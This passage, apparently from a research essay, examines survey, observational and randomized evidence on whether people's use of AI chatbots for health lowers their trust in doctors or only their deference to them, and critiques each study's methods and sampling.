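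Some users also had difficulty getting an appointment. In West Health's survey, 42 percent of recent users wanted help outside normal business hours, 21 percent had no time to make an appointment and 16 percent couldn't get access to a provider. In KFF's survey, 38 percent of users under 30 said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 or over. PBS interviewed an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor. GP appointments are free in Britain, so fees can't explain the 15 percent, but waiting and convenience might.

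Cost and access help explain why some people use AI in place of professional care, but they explain less about AI use in general. Pew found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults. According to KFF, people with and without insurance were about equally likely to use AI for physical health, but 30 percent of uninsured people used it for mental health, compared with 14 percent of insured people. In both KFF's and West Health's surveys, the most common reason for using AI was to get an answer quickly.

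In West Health's survey, 21 percent of recent AI users said they had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. Of the reasons people gave, this is the closest to distrust. Many of these people may well trust doctors less than average, but the bad experience came before they asked the chatbot. A chatbot could still reduce their trust further by responding patiently and agreeing that the doctor was wrong, or help restore it by suggesting how to raise the problem again. West Health didn't ask what happened after they used AI.

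Neither organisation reports distrust of doctors as a reason for using AI, so the surveys can't show how common it is. KFF came closest by asking whether people used AI because they felt its information was as reliable as what a provider would tell them. Eighteen percent called this a major reason, and 65 percent called it at least a minor one. This supports Susskind and Susskind's argument that people will feel less need for professionals when a machine can supply the expertise. It is weaker evidence of lost trust, because someone can think a chatbot is as reliable as a doctor and still think highly of both.

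### The "expertise recession" survey

In August 2026, TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession" as people increasingly question professional credentials* described a survey of 15,428 people by the company Use.AI. Fifty-three percent used AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agreed with it. Forty-six percent said professional credentials carried less weight than they once did because AI users could now investigate claims themselves. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals such as doctors* adds that 64 percent were more confident about challenging professional advice after checking it with AI. The professionals included teachers, managers, journalists and economists as well as doctors.

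Mealha writes in *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* that Use.AI sells subscriptions that bundle several large language models. The company therefore has an interest in presenting AI as a normal way to check what professionals say. Its figures could still be accurate, and its chief executive, Ihor Herasymov, warned that AI had spread confidence faster than knowledge. But the company's interest makes the survey's methods more important, and neither TechSpot nor TechRadar reports how Use.AI found its respondents or exactly what it asked them. The company's releases on two other surveys, *People are turning to chatbots instead of professional help* and *How AI is fueling the expert without expertise economy*, describe the respondents only by number and region.

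A random sample of 15,428 people would have a margin of error of less than 1 point. But even a sample that large would not represent the public if most respondents already used AI, for example because the company recruited its own customers. The results would fit such a sample, since the 53 percent who checked professionals' explanations is close to the 56 percent of West Health's recent users who turned to AI for research after seeing a doctor. If the 53 percent applied only to AI users, and a third of adults used AI in this way, about 18 percent of adults would be checking professionals with it. However, the company also asked about professionals other than doctors, which could make its figure higher.

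The question about credentials has further problems, at least as TechSpot reports it. It combines the claim that credentials matter less with an explanation for why, so respondents who blame scandals or politics have no clear way to answer. It is also unclear whether the question is about the weight respondents themselves give credentials or the weight people in general give them. And it relies on respondents to remember how much weight credentials used to carry.

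Gallup's 2010 poll and Haug's much earlier research both suggest that many patients were already questioning their doctors' advice by 2010, although TechSpot says most people used to "blindly accept" professional advice.

Use.AI defines an expertise recession as a "decline in automatic deference", which fits its questions about checking and challenging advice fairly well. TechRadar changed this to less confidence in professionals in its headline, but none of the reported questions covers whether doctors are competent, honest or concerned for their patients. The survey therefore offers some evidence, from respondents of unknown origin, that AI users defer less to professionals, but it doesn't measure a fall in trust.

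The company's other results also point away from distrust. In its survey of 5,000 adults in the United States, Europe and Latin America, 67 percent said they had used AI in place of at least one paid professional service in the past six months. Of these, 74 percent gave affordability as a main reason, and the company concluded that many were not rejecting human expertise. Only 28 percent of respondents regularly checked AI's advice before acting on it. If that is right, some people may check their professionals' advice more often than the chatbot's, which would be a poor way to decide which advice to trust.

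Surveys need to ask about deference and trust separately, because people who are more comfortable questioning doctors do not necessarily trust them less. In this survey, 70 percent of respondents aged 18 to 34 said AI had made them more comfortable questioning professional advice, compared with 49 percent of those aged 45 and over. Yet in Gallup's December 2024 poll, younger adults were more likely than older adults to rate doctors' honesty highly.

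## Studies of AI users and their own doctors

A few researchers have asked AI users what happened between them and their doctors. In the most detailed of these studies, Ding and Wang found that people in China who thought highly of AI's health explanations also tended to trust doctors more. They conclude that AI may support medical authority rather than undermine it. Their results fit that conclusion, but we might see the same results if AI had no effect on trust.

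### Confirming a diagnosis and explaining it

Ding and Wang began by interviewing 48 adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice in the past year. They recruited participants through the Chinese social networks Xiaohongshu and WeChat, and two-thirds were 25 or younger. Interviewees mostly turned to AI when a symptom bothered them but didn't seem to justify a trip to the hospital, or when it came on at night. Some who tended to panic after searching the web said that a chatbot calmed them down. Others who usually put off seeing a doctor went because the chatbot's answer made the problem sound urgent. One who used to think of questions only after leaving the hospital started bringing a list to appointments.

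Most interviewees said AI had strengthened their trust in doctors or left it intact. Ding and Wang propose two mechanisms. In "diagnosis validation", AI and the doctor reach the same conclusion, and the patient treats the AI's answer as independent confirmation. In "diagnosis comprehension", AI helps the patient understand a diagnosis or treatment that the doctor had little time to explain, which could help even a patient who never doubted the diagnosis.

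In January 2026 the researchers surveyed 546 adults from an online panel to look for both mechanisms. All had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated statements about the quality of AI's explanations, whether AI's assessments matched their doctors', and whether AI had helped them understand their doctors' reasoning. Other statements covered doctors' competence, integrity and benevolence.

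People who rated AI's quality one point higher scored 0.69 points higher on validation and 0.65 points higher on comprehension. Among people with otherwise equal scores, one more point of validation went with 0.15 more points of trust in doctors, and one more point of comprehension went with 0.20 more. Multiplying the two figures for each mechanism gives the part of the link between AI ratings and trust in doctors that runs through that mechanism. The table shows how much more people trusted doctors for each extra point they gave AI.

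| Route from rating AI highly to trusting doctors | Points of trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI confirmed the diagnosis | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| AI helped the patient understand it | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.34 |
| Total | 0.48 | |

So the two mechanisms account for slightly less than half of the link, and the rest has no explanation in the model.

The result for validation also means that people whose AI disagreed with their doctor trusted doctors less. Someone who scored 2 on validation instead of 4 would be expected to score about 0.3 points lower on trust. Respondents averaged 3.66 on validation, so most reported more agreement than disagreement, but a group with more disagreements might have trusted doctors less.

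### When AI and the doctor disagreed

Ding and Wang's interviewees reported few disagreements between the AI and their doctors, and most were about small matters such as the choice of medicine, the cost or how to care for themselves at home. They usually asked the doctor to explain or saw another doctor, and they rarely sided with the AI. The only substantial disagreement the study describes is the shingles case, in which the patient relied on a second doctor to settle it.

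Patients may also use their doctor to check the AI. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, patients trusted the chatbot more when its answers matched their doctor's explanations and less when the two conflicted. However, people with cancer have strong reasons to depend on their specialists, and someone with a sore throat might weigh a chatbot's answer against a doctor's differently.

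A survey from Poland suggests that people can question doctors often without trusting AI more. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 adults recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 880 who had used AI for health, 49.5 percent had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations after using it. The researchers also asked everyone whom they would trust more if a doctor's diagnosis contradicted an earlier suggestion from AI. Fifty-three percent answered "definitely the physician", 41 percent answered "rather the physician", 6 percent were undecided, and nobody chose the AI.

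People seem to be deferring to doctors less without trusting them less. But it is surprising that none of the 1,044 people sided with AI, especially since AI users aged 25 to 34 rated their trust in it at 4.2 out of 5 on average. The question was also hypothetical, and someone whose own pain has gone unexplained for months might answer differently.

Using AI increased reliance on doctors in some cases and reduced it in others. Among the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit, 52 percent said they had booked a visit sooner because of it, while 28 percent said they had at some point given up a visit because the AI's answer suggested they didn't need one. Some may have done both.

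### Why rating AI highly might go with trusting doctors

Ding and Wang's survey has no non-users for comparison and doesn't compare heavy users with light users. The researchers asked how often people used AI but left the answers out of their correlations and models. They measured how trust in doctors varies with people's opinion of AI, which may not match how much they use it, since someone can use a chatbot every day and think it mediocre.

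Their respondents also seem to have been unusually favorable to AI. They rated chatbots 3.66 out of 5 as a trustworthy source of health information, close to the 3.82 they gave doctors. *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* reports a survey in which 92.3 percent trusted a doctor's diagnosis of a serious illness and 14.6 percent trusted ChatGPT's. Differences in the questions and countries may explain some of this gap, but an opt-in sample of people who had recently used AI for their health is likely to favor it.

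Another difficulty is that respondents could have asked AI and the doctor about different illnesses. A person who asked a chatbot about a rash in September and saw a doctor about back pain in November could take part. It is unclear how that person would judge whether the AI's assessment matched the doctor's. They might rely on a general impression that both seemed sensible, which would create a link between the answers without any confirmation.

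A general tendency to trust, or to give generous ratings, could have a similar effect. If it accounted for half of the variation in each rating, the two ratings would have a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.49 that Ding and Wang found, even if neither influenced the other.

The other correlations in the study suggest a more general explanation. Trust in doctors correlated with validation (0.44) and comprehension (0.46), but it correlated about as strongly with taking an active part in appointments (0.45) and feeling able to judge one's symptoms calmly (0.47), which the researchers did not propose as routes to trust. If AI built trust mainly by confirming and explaining diagnoses, we would expect validation and comprehension to have clearly stronger correlations than the other two. The researchers also didn't adjust for age, income, health or anything else that might affect both ratings,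 and they describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

Results from Saudi Arabia are similarly ambiguous. Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 403 people who had used AI for health. Those who found AI easy to use and satisfying were more likely to agree that they trusted doctors more than AI, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.49. These correlations should be negative if good experiences with AI turned people against doctors, but positive ones would also appear if some respondents tended to agree with every statement in the survey.

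Ding and Wang's mechanisms may still be real. Interviewees gave specific accounts of both, and a patient who finally understands why the doctor ordered a scan could plausibly think better of the doctor. But we can't tell from the survey how much of the link comes from such experiences.

### How users could look less trusting when AI changes nothing

Adding non-users to the survey would help, but comparing them with users could still mislead, because people's trust in doctors may influence whether they choose to use AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that 800 of 1,000 adults trust doctors and 200 don't. When chatbots arrive, 30 percent of the trusting people and 60 percent of the distrustful people start using them for health, and nobody's trust changes. About 67 percent of users would then trust doctors, compared with about 88 percent of non-users.

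| | AI users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust doctors | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Don't trust doctors | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Share who trust doctors | 67% | 88% | 80% |

A survey would find AI users 21 points less likely to trust doctors, although AI had no effect on anyone.

Robert Shpiner, an intensive care doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks something like this is happening. In an interview with Patient Care Online, *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*, he calls chatbots one manifestation of distrust, which he considers the bigger disease. He now often senses a wall between himself and a patient's family before he walks into the room. He says people lose trust because of practical problems in getting care, such as long waits for an appointment or for an answer to a message. His experience can't establish whether the distrust came before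 the chatbot use, since a family might have consulted a chatbot before he arrived. But his account does fit the one in five AI users in West Health's survey who had turned to AI after a provider dismissed or ignored them.

Direct evidence that distrust leads people to AI is weak. In the survey that found little trust in ChatGPT's diagnoses, people with less trust in the healthcare system were somewhat more likely to use AI for health, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

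The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Suppose that 45 percent of the 800 trusting people take up AI, but only 20 percent of the 200 distrustful people do. Of the 400 users, 360, or 90 percent, trust doctors. Of the 600 non-users, 440, or 73 percent, do. Now suppose that using AI causes one in ten of the trusting users to lose trust in doctors. That leaves 324 trusting users, or 81 percent of all users. Users would still be more trusting than non-users, so a survey could link AI use to greater trust even though AI had caused 36 people to lose trust in doctors.

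This could happen if people who are closely involved in their own care both see doctors more and ask AI more. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, found that 19 percent overall had used a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 28 percent of those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months. In the survey by Yun and Bickmore, people with a more favorable view of AI in medicine were also more likely to use chatbots for health information (a correlation of 0.31). Some of them may be comfortable with medicine in general.

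Ding and Wang included only people who had recently seen a doctor or other health professional, which could hide harm in another way. Suppose 100 AI users all see doctors, and 80 of them trust doctors. AI causes 10 of the 80 to lose trust, and half of the 30 people who now distrust doctors stop going. A survey limited to people with a recent visit would reach the other 85, of whom 70 trust doctors. Measured trust would rise from 80 to 82 percent because the survey missed the 15 people who stopped going.

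### Whether patients tell their doctors

Research on web searching found that patients' relationships with their doctors tended to benefit when patients discussed with them what they had read. Many AI users don't have that discussion. Of the 519 people in the Polish survey who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5 percent said they had not told their doctor about using AI, and 12 percent said they had.

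Wójcik and colleagues didn't check that an appointment had taken place, so the four in five patients who answered "no" may not all have concealed their use of AI during one. Some may have asked AI, felt better and stayed home. But the share answering "no" was almost the same, at 83 percent, among people who said they had never given up a visit because of AI, so missed visits probably don't explain most of the "no" answers.

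In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 patients and parents affected by rare diseases, mostly in the United States. Of these, 78 percent had not discussed information from AI with a clinician. But 52 of the 115 had never used AI for the disease, so they presumably had nothing to discuss. If the 23 people who had discussed it were all among the 63 users, about 63 percent of users had not.

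That is close to the result in Saudi Arabia, where 66 percent of AI users had not told a doctor or other health professional. In the survey of young Americans, 63 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

In Poland, the most common reason for not telling a doctor about using AI was fear of a negative reaction, which 88 percent of those who answered "no" selected. Seventy-three percent didn't want to undermine the doctor's authority. Only 30 percent said the doctor hadn't asked, and 29 percent hadn't thought it important. Respondents chose from a fixed list and could pick several reasons, which may have inflated the figures. In a survey of more than 1,000 US patients that the appointment-booking company Zocdoc commissioned in February 2026, just over one in five said they had hidden their use of AI from a doctor. That figure may leave out people who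 didn't mention a chatbot but don't think of themselves as hiding it.

These reasons are hard to classify as trust or distrust. Patients who expect a doctor to resent a question have some doubt about the doctor's goodwill, but those who worry about undermining the doctor's authority evidently still respect it.

Doctors' reactions seem milder than patients expect. Ding and Wang's interviewees who told their doctors about using AI mostly got fuller explanations. Among the rare-disease families, 14 of the 23 who raised AI's information found the clinician supportive and nine found the clinician sceptical. Of the roughly 129 people in the Saudi study who had told a professional, about half said the professional made no comment, 28 percent received a warning against using AI, and 19 percent received encouragement. But patients probably tell the doctors they expect to be understanding, so those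 who keep quiet might have had a worse reception.

If a patient doesn't mention that a chatbot wrongly suggested a drug is dangerous, the doctor can't correct the error, and the patient may go home doubting good advice. Some families in the rare-disease survey had more reason than most to doubt what they heard, because they had consulted an average of seven health professionals before getting the right diagnosis. One parent thought AI would have helped them push harder against doctors who dismissed their son's symptoms. Another valued it for "asking a million questions the doctors don't have time for".

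It might help if doctors asked patients whether they had used AI before a visit, and 72% of the Polish respondents thought doctors should ask.

### What doctors expect

Some doctors suspect that more of their patients use AI than tell them about it. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 American doctors in January and February of that year. Thirty percent thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 percent said that most of their patients told them so. Another 29 percent had never had a patient mention it.

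Seventy percent of these doctors thought it was positive or made no difference when patients used general-purpose chatbots for health information or decisions. They were much more divided about second opinions. Forty percent would never or rarely want patients to use AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment plan, while 37 percent would sometimes or definitely want it. Sixty-eight percent were happy for patients to ask AI about medicines and side effects. The doctors had the most reservations about the uses most likely to lead to disagreement with a professional.

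Some clinicians are concerned about patients who upload test results to a chatbot before an appointment, according to an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. In Zocdoc's survey, 77 percent of healthcare providers felt positively about patients using AI for health, but 83 percent had needed to correct misinformation from it.

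Few surveys ask doctors whether patients' use of AI will reduce trust. Faria, Goturi and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic relations in healthcare*, asked a related question in a survey of doctors at a children's hospital in Boston. Only 13 percent of the doctors invited gave usable answers. Of these, 24 percent agreed that AI would make patients trust doctors' decisions more, 30 percent disagreed and 46 percent were neutral. However, the statement was about doctors' own use of AI, and doctors who disagreed may have expected no change rather than a loss of trust. About half of respondents thought that talking to AI could make patients more anxious about their treatment.

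Reviews of earlier studies also found divided opinion, mostly about AI in medical care generally. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* covers 21 studies that asked about the doctor–patient relationship, and reports that 53 to 57 percent of respondents thought AI could harm it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* describes a study of 105 doctors, most of whom expected no effect as long as humans oversaw the AI.

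Even if doctors agreed, their expectations would be weak evidence about patients' trust. Doctors see only the patients who still come, and they often don't know which of them have used AI. A doctor may remember a patient who brought a printout and made an accusation, but never learn that another patient, who asked good questions, had also prepared with a chatbot.

### Following the same patients over time

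No published study appears to have measured patients' trust in their doctors before and after they began using AI chatbots. Such a panel study could separate the effects of AI from the differences between people who do and don't use it. Ding and Wang call for longitudinal research, and Wójcik and colleagues want a study that follows people through single episodes of illness, so that the question to the AI and the visit to the doctor concern the same problem.

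In the first version of the invented example, such a study would find that 67 percent of future AI users trusted doctors before first using a chatbot, and that the same share did afterwards. In the second version, it would find that trust fell from 90 to 81 percent among users and did not change among non-users. A single survey would have led to the wrong conclusion in both versions. The researchers would have to keep interviewing people who stopped seeing doctors.

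Surveys suggest that many adults have still never asked AI about their health, though such people are getting harder to find. Researchers could also start from existing data. In their 50-state survey, Perlis and colleagues asked some Americans more than once about their trust in physicians and hospitals, beginning before ChatGPT's release. If researchers can contact those people again and ask when they started using AI, they would already have a measure of trust from before chatbots could have affected it.

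## Experiments in which AI agrees with or corrects a professional

The surveys of AI users don't show whether disagreement with AI lowers trust in professionals. Several research teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to see an AI either agree with a professional or object. Disagreement sometimes lowered trust in the professional, and a visible mistake lowered it whether or not AI caught the mistake. But most participants were judging a fictional professional they had just encountered. In the closest test with real patients, at a Chinese hospital, those offered a chatbot were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice in full, but they kept their appointments and got the tests and medicines the doctor ordered.

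### Disagreement when nobody knows who is right

In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 135 American adults an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot they had instructed to play a human doctor because real doctors could not have given everyone the same experience. Dr. Alex discussed the stresses of daily life with each participant and recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It then offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

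Disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain, and participants who saw more uncertainty trusted the doctor less. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links laziness to disagreement instead, but the journal abstract links it to agreement, as does an earlier conference paper on the same experiment by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust*.

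These effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, as more than half did. The effects might therefore be stronger with a real doctor. But the researchers couldn't assign people to find the doctor human-like, and CareBot's verdict may have changed how human Dr. Alex seemed. According to Penn State, disagreement created the most uncertainty among people who already believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. This fits the earlier argument that overrating AI makes disagreement more damaging.

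The experiment differed greatly from a patient checking a diagnosis at home, because the doctor asked for the second opinion, the subject was stress management, and nobody risked much by following the wrong advice. It was also small. Even if it had only two groups, each would have had fewer than 70 people, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread).

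Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, ran a much larger vignette experiment with higher imagined stakes. They asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan. In three of the four groups, a radiologist saw a low risk and advised another scan in six months. The first of these groups heard only from the radiologist, the second learned that an AI agreed, and the third learned that the AI saw a higher risk and advised immediate testing. In the fourth group, the AI advised waiting and the radiologist advised immediate testing.

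| | Agreement with the radiologist's advice (1–6) | Rating of the radiologist (10-point scale) | Chose the test the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63% |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63% |
| AI was more cautious | 4.01 | 6.82 | 48% |
| AI was less cautious | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64% |

Only the group with the more cautious AI differed significantly from the others. Its members heard the same advice from the radiologist as the group without AI, so the AI's disagreement must have caused the drop. Nobody told them whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The AI may have supported a choice some participants already favored, since 37 percent of those who heard only from the radiologist also wanted the immediate test.

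Participants do not seem to have penalized the radiologist for being more cautious than the AI, but this result is harder to interpret. No group heard a radiologist recommend immediate testing without an AI involved, so a preference for more testing could have hidden a penalty for disagreeing with the AI. About 40 percent of participants generally preferred to do everything possible in medical situations, and they agreed especially strongly with the radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did. Participants who preferred to do as little as possible agreed with that radiologist less than those whose preferences fell in between.

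Agreement with AI did not measurably improve the radiologist's rating, so the overall effect of these losses depends on how often AI disagrees. Suppose it agrees three-quarters of the time, as in the earlier invented example, and is more cautious than the radiologist in half of the remaining cases. If we take the averages in the table at face value, the radiologist's overall rating would barely change, because small gains after agreement would offset the losses. Those gains could be chance, but even if they are really zero, the overall rating would fall by only about 0.08 points on the ten-point scale. The rating could still fall noticeably among patients whose AI was more cautious.

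### Mistakes that AI catches

Participants in those experiments never learned whether the professional was wrong, but some participants in the academic advising study by Kim and colleagues did. The researchers assigned 157 people to six groups of 22 to 29. In three groups, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice at first. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, used an AI to find it, or got an alert from an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. The other three groups had the same three setups but no mistake. The final schedule was valid in all six groups.

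Without AI, participants' trust averaged 85 out of 100 for an adviser who made no mistake and 64 for one who did. When the adviser could use AI, the averages were 83 and 67. Participants also rated the adviser who made a mistake lower on integrity and benevolence, although the mistake, overlooking a course rule, had little to do with kindness. This resembles Hall and colleagues' finding that opinions of doctors' skill, honesty and caring tend to be correlated.

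People who watched the AI catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than people who saw no mistake, and the presence of AI did not significantly change the penalty for the adviser. The study had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized change in that penalty, so it could have missed a smaller one. The AI was always right and never explained its corrections, so participants had little to judge it by.

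In September 2026, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues reported a medical version with 166 new participants, who imagined being the patient while watching a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. At two points, the technician checked the scan against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or received a verdict from an AI that monitored the scan automatically. In half of the groups, the technician had made a mistake at both points, such as losing sight of the vein, and then corrected it. Every scan ended successfully.

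The table shows how expert the adviser and the technician seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Adviser, no mistake | Adviser, mistake | Technician, no mistake | Technician, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.38 | 5.37 | 4.78 | 4.43 |
| Professional asks AI | 6.13 | 5.20 | 5.41 | 4.57 |
| AI monitors automatically | 6.01 | 5.45 | 6.17 | 5.26 |

When the researchers combined the two studies, which had 323 participants in total, they found that mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the professional. General trust fell from 79 to 68 out of 100, and willingness to use the same professional again fell from 5.6 to 4.6 out of 7. There was no detectable change in trust in the AI or in the professional and the AI as a team. The researchers found no sign that the effect of mistakes differed between advising and medicine, but the studies were too small to rule out a difference.

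Neither the advising study nor the medical study found a statistically reliable difference between the penalty for a mistake made without AI and one made with automatic monitoring. In the advising study, the adviser's perceived expertise fell by about 1 point after a mistake without AI and by 0.6 points with automatic monitoring. In the medical study, the drop was larger with automatic monitoring, at about 0.9 points compared with 0.4 without AI. The smaller drop with AI in the advising study was therefore probably due to chance.

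Automatic monitoring made the technician look more expert, with an average rating of 5.7 compared with 4.6 without AI, counting scans with and without mistakes equally. If AI's presence alone undermined professionals, we would expect the opposite. But technicians without AI stopped to consult a book even when the scan was fine, which may have made them look inexperienced, so some of AI's apparent benefit could come from not having to look anything up. The study is also only indirect evidence about trust in a doctor's diagnosis, because the technician took images for someone else to interpret.

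### Whether the AI or the mistake does the damage

In both of Kim and colleagues' studies, people trusted professionals less after a mistake, even when the professionals found it themselves by consulting a book. Whether the correction comes from an AI seems to matter little.

An AI second opinion might lower trust mainly by revealing mistakes that patients would otherwise never see. But these studies don't test that effect, because participants found out about every mistake, with or without AI. To test it, researchers would need another group in which the adviser makes a mistake and nobody notices. People in that group would presumably trust the adviser about as much as one who made no mistake. If so, an AI that exposed the adviser's mistake could lower trust in the adviser by around 20 points out of 100.

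Madanay and colleagues' results suggest that the possibility of a mistake can also be enough to lower trust, at least when the mistake might be a missed cancer. The radiologist in their vignette may have been right to advise waiting. A patient who trusts the radiologist less after the AI disagrees may be reacting sensibly to new information or giving the AI too much weight. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the vignette includes no information about how accurate the radiologist or the AI is.

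None of these experiments included a second human professional who disagreed with the first. If another radiologist's dissent would have lowered the rating just as much, the damage would come from disagreement in general, and AI would matter mainly because it makes second opinions so easy to get. If people took AI's dissent more seriously than a human's, AI would do more damage than a dissenting colleague. Researchers could easily test this by adding a group that hears the same objection from another doctor.

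These experiments also can't easily show how large the effects would be with a patient's own doctor. One disagreement probably counts for more when there is no history to weigh against it, but a person with an unexplained lump may react more strongly than a participant paid a few dollars to imagine one. The researchers measured trust within minutes, so we don't know whether any of the effects would last until the next appointment.

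### Trials with real patients

*Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Berlin that tested whether consulting software before seeing a doctor affects the visit. The researchers randomly assigned patients with less urgent complaints at two emergency departments and an emergency practice either to use an app called Ada or to receive the usual care. Ada asks multiple-choice questions and suggests one to five possible causes. The researchers also gave the doctor a printout of its report.

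Among the 363 patients in the main analysis, satisfaction with the doctor averaged 78.5 out of 100 with the app and 80.8 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 1.1, so the researchers could not quite rule out a loss of 5 points, which they had decided in advance would matter clinically. Doctors reported that a patient had questioned their authority in 2 of 188 visits with the app and 4 of 184 without it.

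Among patients who had used the app, 40 percent said it had improved their interaction with the doctor and 2 percent said it had harmed it. Yet as a group they were no more satisfied than patients who hadn't used it. This is a reason to be cautious about the surveys in which people said that searching the web had improved their relationship with their doctor.

The Berlin trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and used an app that, unlike a chatbot, can't answer follow-up questions. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot built on a large language model at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 participating doctors, the hospital's system randomly gave half of them access to the chatbot before the appointment. The main analysis covered 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before 17 percent of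 the visits for which they had access.

The chatbot attached warnings to 70 percent of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot shifted medical care in the same direction, reducing the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent, and raising the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23 percent. These changes were concentrated among doctors who had said they were open to what patients learned elsewhere.

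Patients with access to the chatbot were as likely as the others to keep their appointments, buy the medicines prescribed and complete the tests. But in a survey after the visit, 84.5 percent of them said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90 percent of patients without access. They also rated communication with the doctor as slightly less smooth. The chatbot therefore seems to have reduced deference to doctors without much affecting reliance on them. This may be because patients wary of a medicine talked the doctor out of prescribing it, then took what the doctor did prescribe.

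The survey result is less reliable than the hospital records because only 13 percent of patients responded, with a rate of 11 percent among those with access and between 13 and 14 percent among the others. If enough extra patients with access had responded to close that gap, and all of them had intended to comply fully, the share in that group intending to do so would have been about 87 percent, still below 90. But those who responded could differ in other ways too. The effect also looks too large for a chatbot that few patients used. If 17 percent of respondents with access had used it, about a third of those users would have had to become less willing to comply fully to produce a drop of 5.5 points. More likely, users were especially willing to answer the survey, or some of the difference comes from who responded.

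Doctors reported a similar change. The researchers surveyed 171 doctors without having told them about the experiment. Those whose patients had access to the chatbot reported less compliance but smoother communication than doctors whose patients did not, although both differences were imprecise. Among patients who reported using the chatbot, 81 percent said they had told the doctor, far more than in the Polish survey. Patients may find it easier to mention a chatbot that the hospital itself offered them.

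Chen, Li and colleagues didn't report a direct measure of trust. Intending to comply is related to trust, but a patient may hesitate to take an antibiotic after reading about its side effects and still think the doctor competent and honest. The hospital records for October to December 2025 are somewhat reassuring, because patients who had been given access returned about as often as the others. However, they may have had few other hospitals to choose from, and patients in China rarely see the same specialist repeatedly, so the trial provides little evidence about lasting relationships.

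Other trials have used chatbots in real care but haven't tested the effect of AI agreeing with or correcting a doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied a chatbot that takes a patient's history and orders tests before a specialist visit. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, it shortened consultations and increased patient satisfaction. Because it assisted the doctor, it wasn't an independent check on the doctor's judgement. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 American adults to use one of three chatbots and surveyed participants straight after the conversation, before they could judge a doctor's response. Every participant got a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

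*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) followed patients into a primary care visit. Their trust in AI rose after they used a diagnostic system called AMIE and was still higher after they had seen their doctor. This finding doesn't show whether their trust in doctors changed. Patients also rated AMIE lower on trust than people in simulated consultations had, another sign that simulations may be a poor guide to real care.

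### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or go without one and then measured their trust in their own doctor over repeated visits. Such a trial would recruit adults who have a regular doctor and rarely use AI for health. Before assigning groups, researchers would measure participants' trust in that doctor and in doctors generally, using scales like those of Dugan and colleagues. They would also ask how often participants check medical advice, which those scales don't cover.

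One group would then get a chatbot and be encouraged to use it before and after appointments, while another would get neither the chatbot nor the encouragement. A third group could text the same questions to a doctor, which would show whether AI affects trust differently from other second opinions. Researchers would repeat their questions about trust for at least a year and keep interviewing people who stopped seeing their doctor. With permission, they could also compare the chatbot's answers with medical records and ask independent doctors which was right when the two disagreed.

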